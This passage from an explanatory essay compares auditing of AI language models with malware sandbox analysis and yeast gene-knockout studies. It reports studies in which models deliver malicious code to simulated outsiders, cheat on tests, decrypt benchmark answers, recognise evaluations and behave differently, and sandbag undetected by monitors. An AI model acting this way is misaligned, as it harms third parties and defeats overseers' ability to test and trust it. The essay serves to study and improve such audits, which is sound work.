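This is strong evidence that missing information does not explain the attack, since the model could state the relevant facts when asked and attacked anyway. The replays are weaker evidence about which facts matter, because the researchers mixed the clarifications at random and varied only how many there were. The final step comes closest to changing a single factor, but the new section also repeated that the maintainers were real and out of scope. The edited summary also still listed the malicious code among the next steps, so the replays measure whether a model abandons an attack already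 under way, not whether it would start one.

Järviniemi and colleagues addressed the second question with 100 new scenarios, each giving the model a different simulated hacking challenge and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. A model that looked roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in a broad audit therefore misbehaved much more often in this narrow setting. Run length may explain part of the gap, since 153 of Opus 4.8's 200 runs filled the model's available context before their planned end.

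GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in 500 runs, but in the reasoning it wrote before acting, it mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason for stopping. Similarly, a sandbox log can show no malicious activity because the malware sample crashed. Opus 5.5 also delivered no malicious code, and it mostly gave scope or harm as the reason, though newer Anthropic models also wrote more often that they might be in an alignment test.

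The simulated tools protected outsiders but made the tests somewhat less realistic. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the replays.

Auditors can also question a model partway through a run, which has no equivalent in a sandbox. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. But a classifier found that the tool results pointed towards a link between the maintainer and the exercise in only one run, and against it in 18. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They add that they can't verify a model's account of itself, and that the evidence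 about how training might have caused this is indirect.

### Changing a belief instead of the surroundings

An experiment can also change what a model has learned about the people judging it. Training often rewards a model when a grader approves of its output, and the grader usually wants roughly what users want. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore be trying to help the user or to please the grader.

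*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes an experiment on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later versions more often chose the one the grader favoured.

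The design follows the reverse engineer's practice of seeking an input for which two guesses lead to different predictions. A malware analyst can do something similar by changing the clock, but cannot teach a program a new belief about who is watching. One weakness of the method is that teaching a model a belief requires further training, which may change more than the belief.

### No branches to count

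Küchler and colleagues found that an average sandbox run executed about 22% of a program's code. Auditors have no comparable figure for a dense neural network, because it uses nearly all its weights on every input. The software performs essentially the same operations on any text, so one harmless message covers about as much of the code as a hundred hostile scenarios.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore*. They counted neurons, the units of a network that each compute one activation. A neuron is covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold $t$ on at least one test input. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with the set of neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

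$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|},$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. Ten random inputs were enough to execute all the code of the networks they studied, but covered less than 34% of the neurons. Their tool then altered inputs to activate more neurons and, at the same time, to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. It found thousands of errors, including some in networks that detect malware. The disagreements are what exposed these errors, though, so the tool's success is weak support for coverage as a measure of how thorough a test is.

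In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test sets designed to have higher neuron coverage and found that they exposed fewer defects. The inputs also looked less natural, and the networks' outputs were skewed towards particular categories.

One likely reason is that neurons are poor counterparts of basic blocks. A block either runs or does not, and does the same job each time, whereas a neuron is active to some degree, usually contributes to many behaviours, and counts as covered only if its activation passes an arbitrary threshold. Tests can activate each neuron separately and still miss the unusual combination that a harmful answer may need. Both papers studied networks far smaller than current language models, but larger networks have the same problem.

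Auditors can instead vary the scenario systematically, as sandbox researchers vary the environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) varied the motivation for the work, the type of activity, whether the model faced replacement, and how much autonomy it had. A grid like this records which combinations the auditors tried, but they can't tell what share of the model's possible behaviour they saw, because nobody knows how many other factors matter.

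### Events and judgements

A log of system calls shows whether a program asked the operating system to delete a file. An agent's transcript shows some things nearly as clearly, such as whether a model submitted code to a project, so the delivery rates from AISI's 100 scenarios are fairly reliable. But deciding whether a sentence is deceptive or a reason is bad requires judgement.

Järviniemi and colleagues had to make many such judgements. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered invalid when models claimed that the maintainer was simulated. The most common concerned CLAUDE.md, a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant. In about 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the file as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers explain each verdict, so readers can dispute individual verdicts.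 They used Opus 5 to apply the list to the models' answers. Opus 5 was also the auditor and one of the models under test, so it classified its own transcripts too.

The wording of a question can also change the result. When the researchers asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison frequently attacked even when they answered yes. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between answer and action. Logs can also contain things the target never did. Depending on the model, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts with summarised reasoning contained refusals to continue. The researchers think these came from a separate model that wrote the summaries.

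Auditors can reduce this problem by describing what a model did without assigning a motive. For example, AISI reports that models "cheat" in capability tests, but the word does not necessarily imply that they meant to deceive anyone. AISI also reviews the transcripts manually before publishing those results. But auditors often need to establish the motive, and that requires further experiments such as the replays.

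### Forcing a model down a path

Moser and colleagues' tool made malware take a branch that it would otherwise have skipped. The nearest equivalent for a language model is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. A model produces text one fragment at a time, basing each fragment on all the text before it, including the auditor's words. Models usually refuse at the start of an answer, so a model whose answer already begins with "Certainly, the first step is" may continue instead of refusing.

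The arithmetic of text generation shows what a prefill can establish. Let $x$ be the prompt, $p$ the prefilled words and $c$ the continuation. The probability that the model would produce the whole answer unaided is

$$P(p, c \mid x) = P(p \mid x) \cdot P(c \mid x, p).$$

Prefilling measures only how often a model continues a harmful opening it has been given. If a model continues the opening half the time but would write it only once in a billion answers, the full harmful answer will appear about once in two billion. The auditor can calculate the chance of the opening if the model's probabilities are available, but multiplying the two chances covers only one wording, and the model may reach the same behaviour through many others.

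Auditors can also prefill a whole history. An AISI test starts a model partway through a task, after reasoning and actions that begin to sabotage safety research, and checks how it behaves from there. Anthropic used a related method on Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. According to the summary of the system card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic resampled transcripts from its coding tool under two prefill conditions, and Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both.

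An auditor can also leave the chat format. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The auditor can omit the markers, so that the model continues the text as if it were an ordinary document, or can have the model write the user's turns. Safety training concentrates on the assistant's turns, so information that the assistant withholds may appear in other text. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to conceal an objective, and it revealed information about that objective when writing as the user. But a model may also make things up when it writes as somebody else, so the auditor needs to confirm such information in another way.

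Moser and colleagues' tool normally supplied an input that would have led the program down the same path, but none of these methods does. Without such an input, a forced answer shows what a model can produce, but is much weaker evidence of what it will do in use. The strength of the evidence depends on how the model could have reached the starting point. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 had written most of the history itself during a real run, so its starting point was close to one it had actually reached. The other models were given Mythos 5's half-finished attack, so their results show how they respond to such a situation, but not how often they would get into it.

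## What happens when the system behaves differently under test?

A sandbox log or an audit transcript can be accurate and still mislead if the system behaves differently elsewhere. Malware analysts have measured how much programs' behavior varies on real computers, and have ways to check whether a program is reacting to the analysis itself. Auditors of language models need the same check, but find it harder to separate the test from the task.

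### One program on many computers

In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million Windows computers. Each trace recorded what a program did during one run. An antivirus company had collected the traces in 2018 from customers who agreed to share data. The customers had started the programs themselves, before anyone knew which ones were malicious. A year later, the researchers used the verdicts of many antivirus products to label 2,424 of the programs as malware and 22,443 as benign. Every program had run on at least ten computers.

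The researchers counted each run's actions, such as creating a file or changing a registry setting. They measured a program's variation by its interquartile range, the gap between the counts one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. A few crashed runs hardly affect this measure. The median range was 59 actions for malware and 8 for benign programs. The researchers reported that malware varied about six times as much overall, although these medians imply slightly more than seven. For file creation alone, it varied 15 times as much.

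The details of the actions varied too. Benign programs used different file names on different computers, but mostly kept the same names from week to week on any one computer. At least half of the malware samples did not reuse their file names even on the same computer.

This variation can mislead an analyst who has only one trace per sample. Avllazagaj and colleagues tested a well-known method that sorts malware into families by behaviour, using several traces of each sample. For a third of the samples, the method put traces of the same file into different groups.

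Running the malware on a few more computers helps a good deal. File names from one computer were enough to recognise 82% of a sample's runs on average. Names from three computers raised this to about 90%, and further computers added little. With folder paths, the recognition rate took seven computers to level off. These figures measure how often an analyst could recognise the malware again, which is easier than seeing everything it does. The traces also contained no network activity, which probably varies more.

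### Reasons for a difference

Some variation in behavior simply reflects ordinary differences in the environment. The Ramnit worm creates a large number of mutexes on some computers as part of an attempt to gain administrator rights through a flaw in one version of Windows 7. It skips the attempt on other versions, or when it already has those rights.

Behaviour also changes over time. One sample stopped downloading other programs in April 2018 but continued its other activity. The researchers suspect that such changes mostly affect malware that relies on outside servers. They recommended running a sample again after three to four weeks, though they learned more from running samples on different computers than on different days.

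The remaining cause is deliberate concealment. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and exits or behaves harmlessly if it finds them. Avllazagaj and colleagues did not try to measure how much of the variation this caused. Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues cite two earlier estimates in *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010). In one, under 1% of the samples in a large database used known checks or protective tools that defeated the sandbox. In the other, about 4% of samples behaved differently inside a virtual machine. Both figures are old, and the share can be far higher within a family, as it was for Formbook in Alrawi's experiment. But they suggest that concealment is often not the reason two runs of a sample differ.

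### Comparing two machines with the same inputs

Balzarotti and colleagues wanted to detect concealment without mistaking ordinary variation for it. Their tool first runs a sample on a reference machine without the analysis software and records every system call and the operating system's reply. It then runs the sample in the analysis system and supplies the recorded replies, so the program reads the same date, files and network data. It then compares the two sequences of calls.

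The reasoning is simple. Write $B(p, i, m)$ for the behaviour of program $p$ when it receives inputs $i$ on machine $m$. If

$$B(p, i, m_{\text{reference}}) \neq B(p, i, m_{\text{analysis}}),$$

then the inputs cannot explain the difference, because they are the same on both sides. The program must have responded to the machine itself, for example to how long its instructions took.

Replay prevented false alarms. The researchers took ten malware samples known to contain no checks for virtual machines and ran each on both systems. Without replay, five behaved differently on the two systems, so a simple comparison would have wrongly flagged them. With replay, none did. The tool also flagged all of another ten samples, which had protective packaging known to interfere with the sandbox, and all six versions of a bot to which the researchers had added a check.

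These are small tests, and the prototype could not follow a program after it started a second process. A sample that recognises both machines may behave the same way on each and go undetected. When the tool finds a difference, the analyst learns that the program is reacting to the sandbox but still has to find out what it does elsewhere. Balzarotti and colleagues proposed sending flagged samples to a slower system that is harder for malware to detect. Analysts can also make the sandbox look more like a computer in use, or collect traces from real computers, as the antivirus company did.

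### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean several things that need to be measured separately. A model may be able to tell a test from real use. It may say it is being tested, in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. And it may act differently because of what it has recognised. Only a change in behaviour distorts an audit's result, but most published figures are about recognition and statements because these are easier to measure.

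One way to measure recognition is to ask. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed models 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about where it came from. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ is "test" and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k .$$

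The researchers then calculated how often a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one, the same measure Küchler and colleagues used for their malware classifier. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Earlier, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between their scores does not measure progress.

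The scores depend heavily on method. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them, so a benchmark's mix of transcripts can change which model appears most aware. The scores also depend on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive was to measure performance, but usually said that the conversation had come from a test. Asking also prompts a model to consider a possibility it might otherwise have ignored, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

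With white-box access, researchers can look for recognition without asking. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair suggesting a real user ($x_i^{+}$) and the other an evaluator ($x_i^{-}$). From the activations $a$ at a chosen layer, they calculated the average difference:

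$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right).$$

Projecting a new prompt's activations onto the direction $v$ shows whether the model represents the prompt more like real use or more like a test. At each model's best layer, this projection separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7.

The models' answers seldom mentioned being tested. Another model checked 3,000 answers from each and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal measure also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, since the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19. The rarity of such mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot detect a test. However, the internal measure may partly reflect differences in writing style between benchmark questions and casual chat.

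### What the system cards report

Developers now publish similar measurements for their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview during its behavioural audit. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The activations alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of conversation turns, the text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%, so someone reading only the text would have missed most of the turns with clear signs.

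cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the latest figure, from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In that card, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is not directly comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because a score of 6 requires evidence that awareness shaped a choice the model made. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that takes extra care in a test could get the same score as one that attacks because it thinks nobody in the scenario is real.

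OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Both measures depend on what the model writes. The card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A fall in either measure could therefore mean that the model behaves better or just that it is less open.

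Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' measured awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Does recognition change what models do?

The closest counterpart to comparing traces from two machines is comparing a model's behavior in tests and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, comparing six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests.

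One would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when someone is watching. Hsu and Arnesen attribute the result to models often guessing wrongly what a test is for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. For example, an agent that thinks a safety test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary use.

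A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about purpose. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. Still, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the other tempting tasks but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. Its good record on the tempting tasks may therefore be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

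Recognising a test can also distort measures of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Neither the size nor the direction of the effect seems to carry over from one model or test to another, so auditors have to measure it each time.

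### Steering a model away from recognising the test

Rewriting the prompt can change how a model represents its situation, but it also changes the test. Auditors can instead steer the model with a direction like Heidari's $v$, which leaves the prompt unchanged and is meant to make the model process the test more like a real request.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a distinctive style during tests but not in real use. When they steered the model, it wrote code as if in real use even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. Because they had trained this difference into the model, they knew the correct result.

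With an ordinary model, nobody knows what the unobserved behaviour should look like. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a test of whether models favour their own survival. If a model had been hiding this bias because it recognised the test, suppressing recognition should have increased its score. Suppression hardly changed the score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Steering the model towards recognition reduced its score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the rate of words that suggest awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%. The model therefore scores lower when it is more aware of a test, but such awareness probably had little effect on its original score.

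These results depend on whether the direction changes recognition and little else. *SteerCheck* (2026) lists other ways a direction might change behaviour, such as disrupting the model generally or making it more inclined to oppose the user. The usual control adds another direction of the same length. *SteerCheck* recommends matching controls by how much they disturb the model's output instead, though its main evidence concerns one behaviour and one layer per model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to take such side effects seriously, reporting that steering the model GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did.

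Changing the prompt sometimes works better than steering. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to print a marker whenever it treated a prompt as a test. Telling the model in one sentence that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero, and steering worked less well. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) combined steering with cleaning up telltale features of the prompt. Across 200 prompts that small models readily recognised as tests, the combination changed the models' behaviour about 71% of the time, more than either method alone.

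### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a low score could lead them to release it with too few. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch this. A red team prepared five models, and a separate blue team of auditors had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

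In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and measure activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared a sandbagger called Cedar the only model fit to release. Cedar's wrong answers looked like honest mistakes by a weaker model. For example, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. A real weaker model answered 6.

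Honest models also caused false alarms. The red team had made one small model, Yew, look larger by adding layers that did nothing. The auditors expected better performance from a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for deception. An automated transcript reader treated another honest model's 49.9% accuracy as a possible sign of deliberately mediocre performance.

Activation measurements pointed to Cedar, but the blue team did not fully trust them. The measurements also gave false alarms when an honest model used double negatives, one of the habits the red team had planted.

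In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed Cedar. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time and partly because the training sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for removing possible sandbagging before a test, but consider it less reliable for detection. They add that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that come to underperform on their own. They also caution that one team and ten models across all their games are too few to estimate a detection rate.

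Psychologists who assess people suspected of faking memory loss have a different test. Someone who really does not know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score about what guessing would give, while someone who avoids the right answers will score below it. On 100 questions with two options each, the probability of getting at most 35 right by guessing is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{35}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.002,$$

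so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that had instructions to do badly. Their scores did not fall below chance in the way the test requires. They tended to choose answers by position in the list, which can leave a score close to guessing. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed up this pattern as a possible warning sign, but noted that a more capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

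Asking models directly whether they sandbagged is unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to three of 11 such questions, and a smaller version wrongly answered yes to six. A stated plan to underperform is not conclusive either. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some models announced such a plan in their reasoning and then produced correct code.

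Current models can hide underperformance, at least when instructed to. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so without detection by its monitors, and Transformer quotes the company's assessment that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This is evidence only of ability, since the model was told to underperform. But it means that auditors can infer little about whether Astra sandbags from a failure to detect it.

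### Why nobody can simply remove the check

A malware author writes a check for sandboxes as particular instructions, so an analyst who finds them can force the other branch. One of the reverse engineers in Votipka's study did this with a check for a debugger. By contrast, nobody writes a language model's ability to recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues examined the training stages of two Olmo models and found that the distinction between tests and real use was already present after the initial training on text. It became clearer when developers trained the models to follow instructions. Hua, discussing Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also notes that awareness of being tested grew during the later stages of training.

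Recognising a test also seems to draw on general competence. Singh and Chaudhary found that smaller models recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the context. An auditor can fix a telltale format, but it is harder to remove a model's ability to notice that a story does not make sense, because the model needs the same skill to spot a fraudulent email or an implausible request.

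The assumption behind the replay method of Balzarotti and colleagues also fails for language models. The method works because a program's inputs and its machine are separate, so an analyst can hold $i$ fixed and change only $m$. A language model gets its evidence about the setting from its input text, so any change that makes a test look more real also changes the input. Apart from random choices in generating text, its behaviour is closer to $B(p, i)$. Auditors can compare similar situations, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but some of the difference in behaviour may come from the situations. Steering is closer to the original design because it keeps the text fixed, although it changes the model.

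Some researchers therefore aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should do this and may say when it suspects a test. Developers can train a model to be consistent, an option malware analysts don't have with malware, but auditors still have to confirm that the training worked.

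### Evidence from real use

Records of real use avoid much of the problem, but both fields depend on people's willingness to share them. The antivirus company collected traces from customers who had opted in, and removed identifying information. Conversations with a language model are harder to make anonymous, because people write about their health, work and families in their own words. Li and colleagues used publicly available conversations, and acknowledge that these probably do not match any company's traffic.

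Such records also arrive late. The malware in the 2018 data had already run on customers' computers. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model uses tools, but any misbehaviour this reveals has already involved a user.

Developers can get some of the benefit before release by reusing old conversations. They remove an earlier model's last reply and have the new model write its own, so the new model responds to a real person's request. OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

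Reused conversations still contain the earlier model's words. Even after Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the identity of the original model affected how real the conversation looked. The conversations also include only requests that people thought worth making to the earlier model, so they leave out anything users will attempt only with a more capable one.

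## What do biologists learn by disabling genes?

Tests and records of real use show what a system does, but not which of its parts are responsible. Biologists investigate this by removing parts. If a yeast strain grows well on the sugar galactose but an otherwise identical strain without a particular gene does not, that gene matters for growth on galactose. Researchers make the same inference when they ablate parts of a neural network.

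The inference is fairly safe because the two strains differ in only one gene. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (2023) contrasts this with studies that look for links between genes and traits in human populations. People differ in many genes and in their circumstances, so a gene that is correlated with a trait may not cause it.

But the conclusion covers only the trait the biologist measured, in that strain and under those conditions, and it leaves open what the gene does. In *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002) found that yeast without the gene *GCS1* grew poorly in concentrated solutions, alkaline medium and medium with few nutrients. Cells need this gene for secretion, and the researchers suspect that without it, some proteins in the cell's membranes stop working. Someone who had tested only alkaline medium might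 have concluded that *GCS1* specifically protects yeast against alkali.

### One deletion at a time

This finding came from a project to delete every gene in baker's yeast, one gene per strain. Giaever and colleagues replaced each gene with DNA containing two barcodes, 20-letter sequences that identify the strain. They could then grow thousands of strains in one flask and tell which were growing slowly by how quickly their barcodes became rare.

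The method is sensitive because small differences in growth accumulate. Suppose a strain grows at a fraction $w$ of the normal rate. After $t$ generations of normal yeast, its abundance relative to normal yeast has changed by a factor of

$$2^{(w-1)t}.$$

A strain that grows 10% more slowly than normal has $w = 0.9$. After 15 generations, when the team took its last samples, that strain would have fallen to about 35% of its original relative abundance.

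The team deleted 5,916 genes, about 96% of those they attempted. Only 1,105 of these (18.7%) were essential, meaning that yeast could not grow without them in a rich medium containing glucose. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly. So deletion had no detectable effect on growth in this medium for roughly seven genes in ten.

Other conditions revealed more effects. Galactose use was one of the best-studied processes in yeast, yet the team found ten genes that nobody had known to matter for it. They also found 62 strains that were sensitive to salty medium. For 47 of these, the sensitivity was a new finding, although two earlier genome-wide searches had looked for such genes.

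In 2008, Hillenmeyer and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,144 assays of the deletion strains under different chemicals and environmental stresses. They found a measurable effect on growth for 97% of the deletions. The percentage depends on the cut-off, because so many assays will produce some effects by chance. If each assay had a 1% false-positive rate, a deletion that did nothing would still appear to affect growth in about 11 of them. But the smaller study also suggests that a deletion with no effect in rich medium may well have one under other conditions.

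The choice of strain also limits which experiments biologists can run. The standard deletion strains cannot make certain nutrients, so biologists have to supply them and cannot test the strains on the simplest growth media. *Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection* describes tests of 4,772 deletions in a strain without these defects, using 28 combinations of carbon and nitrogen sources.

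Giaever and colleagues also asked whether yeast needs the genes it switches on, by comparing their results with earlier measurements of gene activity in four of the same conditions. In galactose, fewer than 7% of the genes that became significantly more active were also necessary for optimal growth. The figure was 3.0% in alkaline medium, 0.88% in salt and 0.34% in sorbitol, a sugar alcohol. Many of the necessary genes showed no significant change in activity. An investigator who used activity to identify the genes needed for optimal growth would therefore mostly have picked the wrong ones.

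### Redundancy and pairs of genes

A deletion may have no effect because of redundancy: another part of the cell can already do the same job. The simplest case is a duplicate gene. Giaever and colleagues found that 8.5% of non-essential genes had a close relative elsewhere in the yeast genome, compared with 1% of essential genes. This fits the idea that duplicates protect against deletion, but most of the genes that yeast can live without have no such duplicate. Cells can also reach the same result by different routes, using genes that do not resemble each other.

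Biologists look for redundancy by disabling two genes at once. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the fitness of the two single mutants, measured as growth relative to normal yeast, and $f_{ab}$ the fitness of the double mutant. If the genes act independently, each deletion should reduce growth by the same proportion whether or not the other gene is present. The expected fitness of the double mutant is therefore the product of the other two, and the genetic interaction is the difference between observation and expectation:

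$$\varepsilon_{ab} = f_{ab} - f_a f_b.$$

Suppose one deletion reduces fitness to 0.9 and the other to 0.8. The double mutant should have a fitness of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If its observed fitness is only 0.10, the interaction is $0.10 - 0.72 = -0.62$. A value this negative suggests that each gene was limiting the damage from the loss of the other. In the extreme case, called synthetic lethality, the cell survives either deletion but dies from both. A positive interaction means the double mutant does better than expected. This can happen when both genes belong to one pathway, because after the first deletion breaks the pathway, the second can do little further harm.

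Multiplication is only one way to define independence. A biologist could add the losses instead, which predicts 0.70 in this example and makes hardly any difference. For two sicker mutants, each with a fitness of 0.5, multiplying the fitnesses predicts 0.25 and adding the losses predicts 0. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.12 would have a negative interaction if the biologist multiplied and a positive one if the biologist added.

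Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form about 18 million pairs. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested most of these pairs in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, building about 23 million double mutants that covered 5,416 genes. The mutants outnumbered the pairs partly because the team used several versions of many essential genes. Deleting an essential gene kills yeast, so they used versions that work less well as the temperature rises, and grew the yeast at a temperature that weakened it without killing it.

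They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so only around 4% of the double mutants differed detectably from expectation. The count depends on the cut-off, and Costanzo and colleagues suggest three on their data page. The most lenient requires only statistical significance, while the strictest also requires an interaction below −0.12 or above 0.16. A stricter cut-off removes false interactions but also discards some real ones.

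Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as non-essential genes, so leaving them out would have missed the most connected part of the network. Genes whose proteins work together tend to interact with the same partners, so biologists can guess what a gene does by finding genes of known function with a similar pattern of interactions. Negative interactions are more useful for this than positive ones, which often reflect general effects on the cell.

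Even this map covers only pairs. The same 6,000 genes form about 36 billion groups of three, and if two other genes can back up a gene, biologists might discover what it does only by disabling all three.

### Cells that adjust to a missing gene

Redundancy exists before a biologist disables a gene, while compensation is a response to the loss, in which the cell changes the activity of other genes. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes a case of redundancy without compensation. Zebrafish without the gene *smyd1b* develop muscle disease, and researchers can rescue them by artificially increasing the activity of a related gene, *smyd1a*. Evidently *smyd1a* can do the job, but the mutants do not increase its activity on their own.

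Biologists can disable a gene permanently by mutating it, or reduce its output temporarily, which is called a knockdown. In zebrafish, they often do the latter with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that block the RNA copies through which a gene acts. Mutating a zebrafish gene often does less damage than knocking it down, although one would expect it to do more. Compensation became a prominent explanation for this difference.

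*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* summarises the best-known case, which Rossi and colleagues reported in 2015. Zebrafish with a mutated *egfl7* gene had no obvious defects, while fish with the same gene knocked down had severely malformed blood vessels. Only the mutants had increased the activity of related genes called Emilins. Another team found a similar pattern with *actc1b*, a muscle gene. Mutants switched on a related gene and had only mild muscle defects, but the knockdown caused severe ones.

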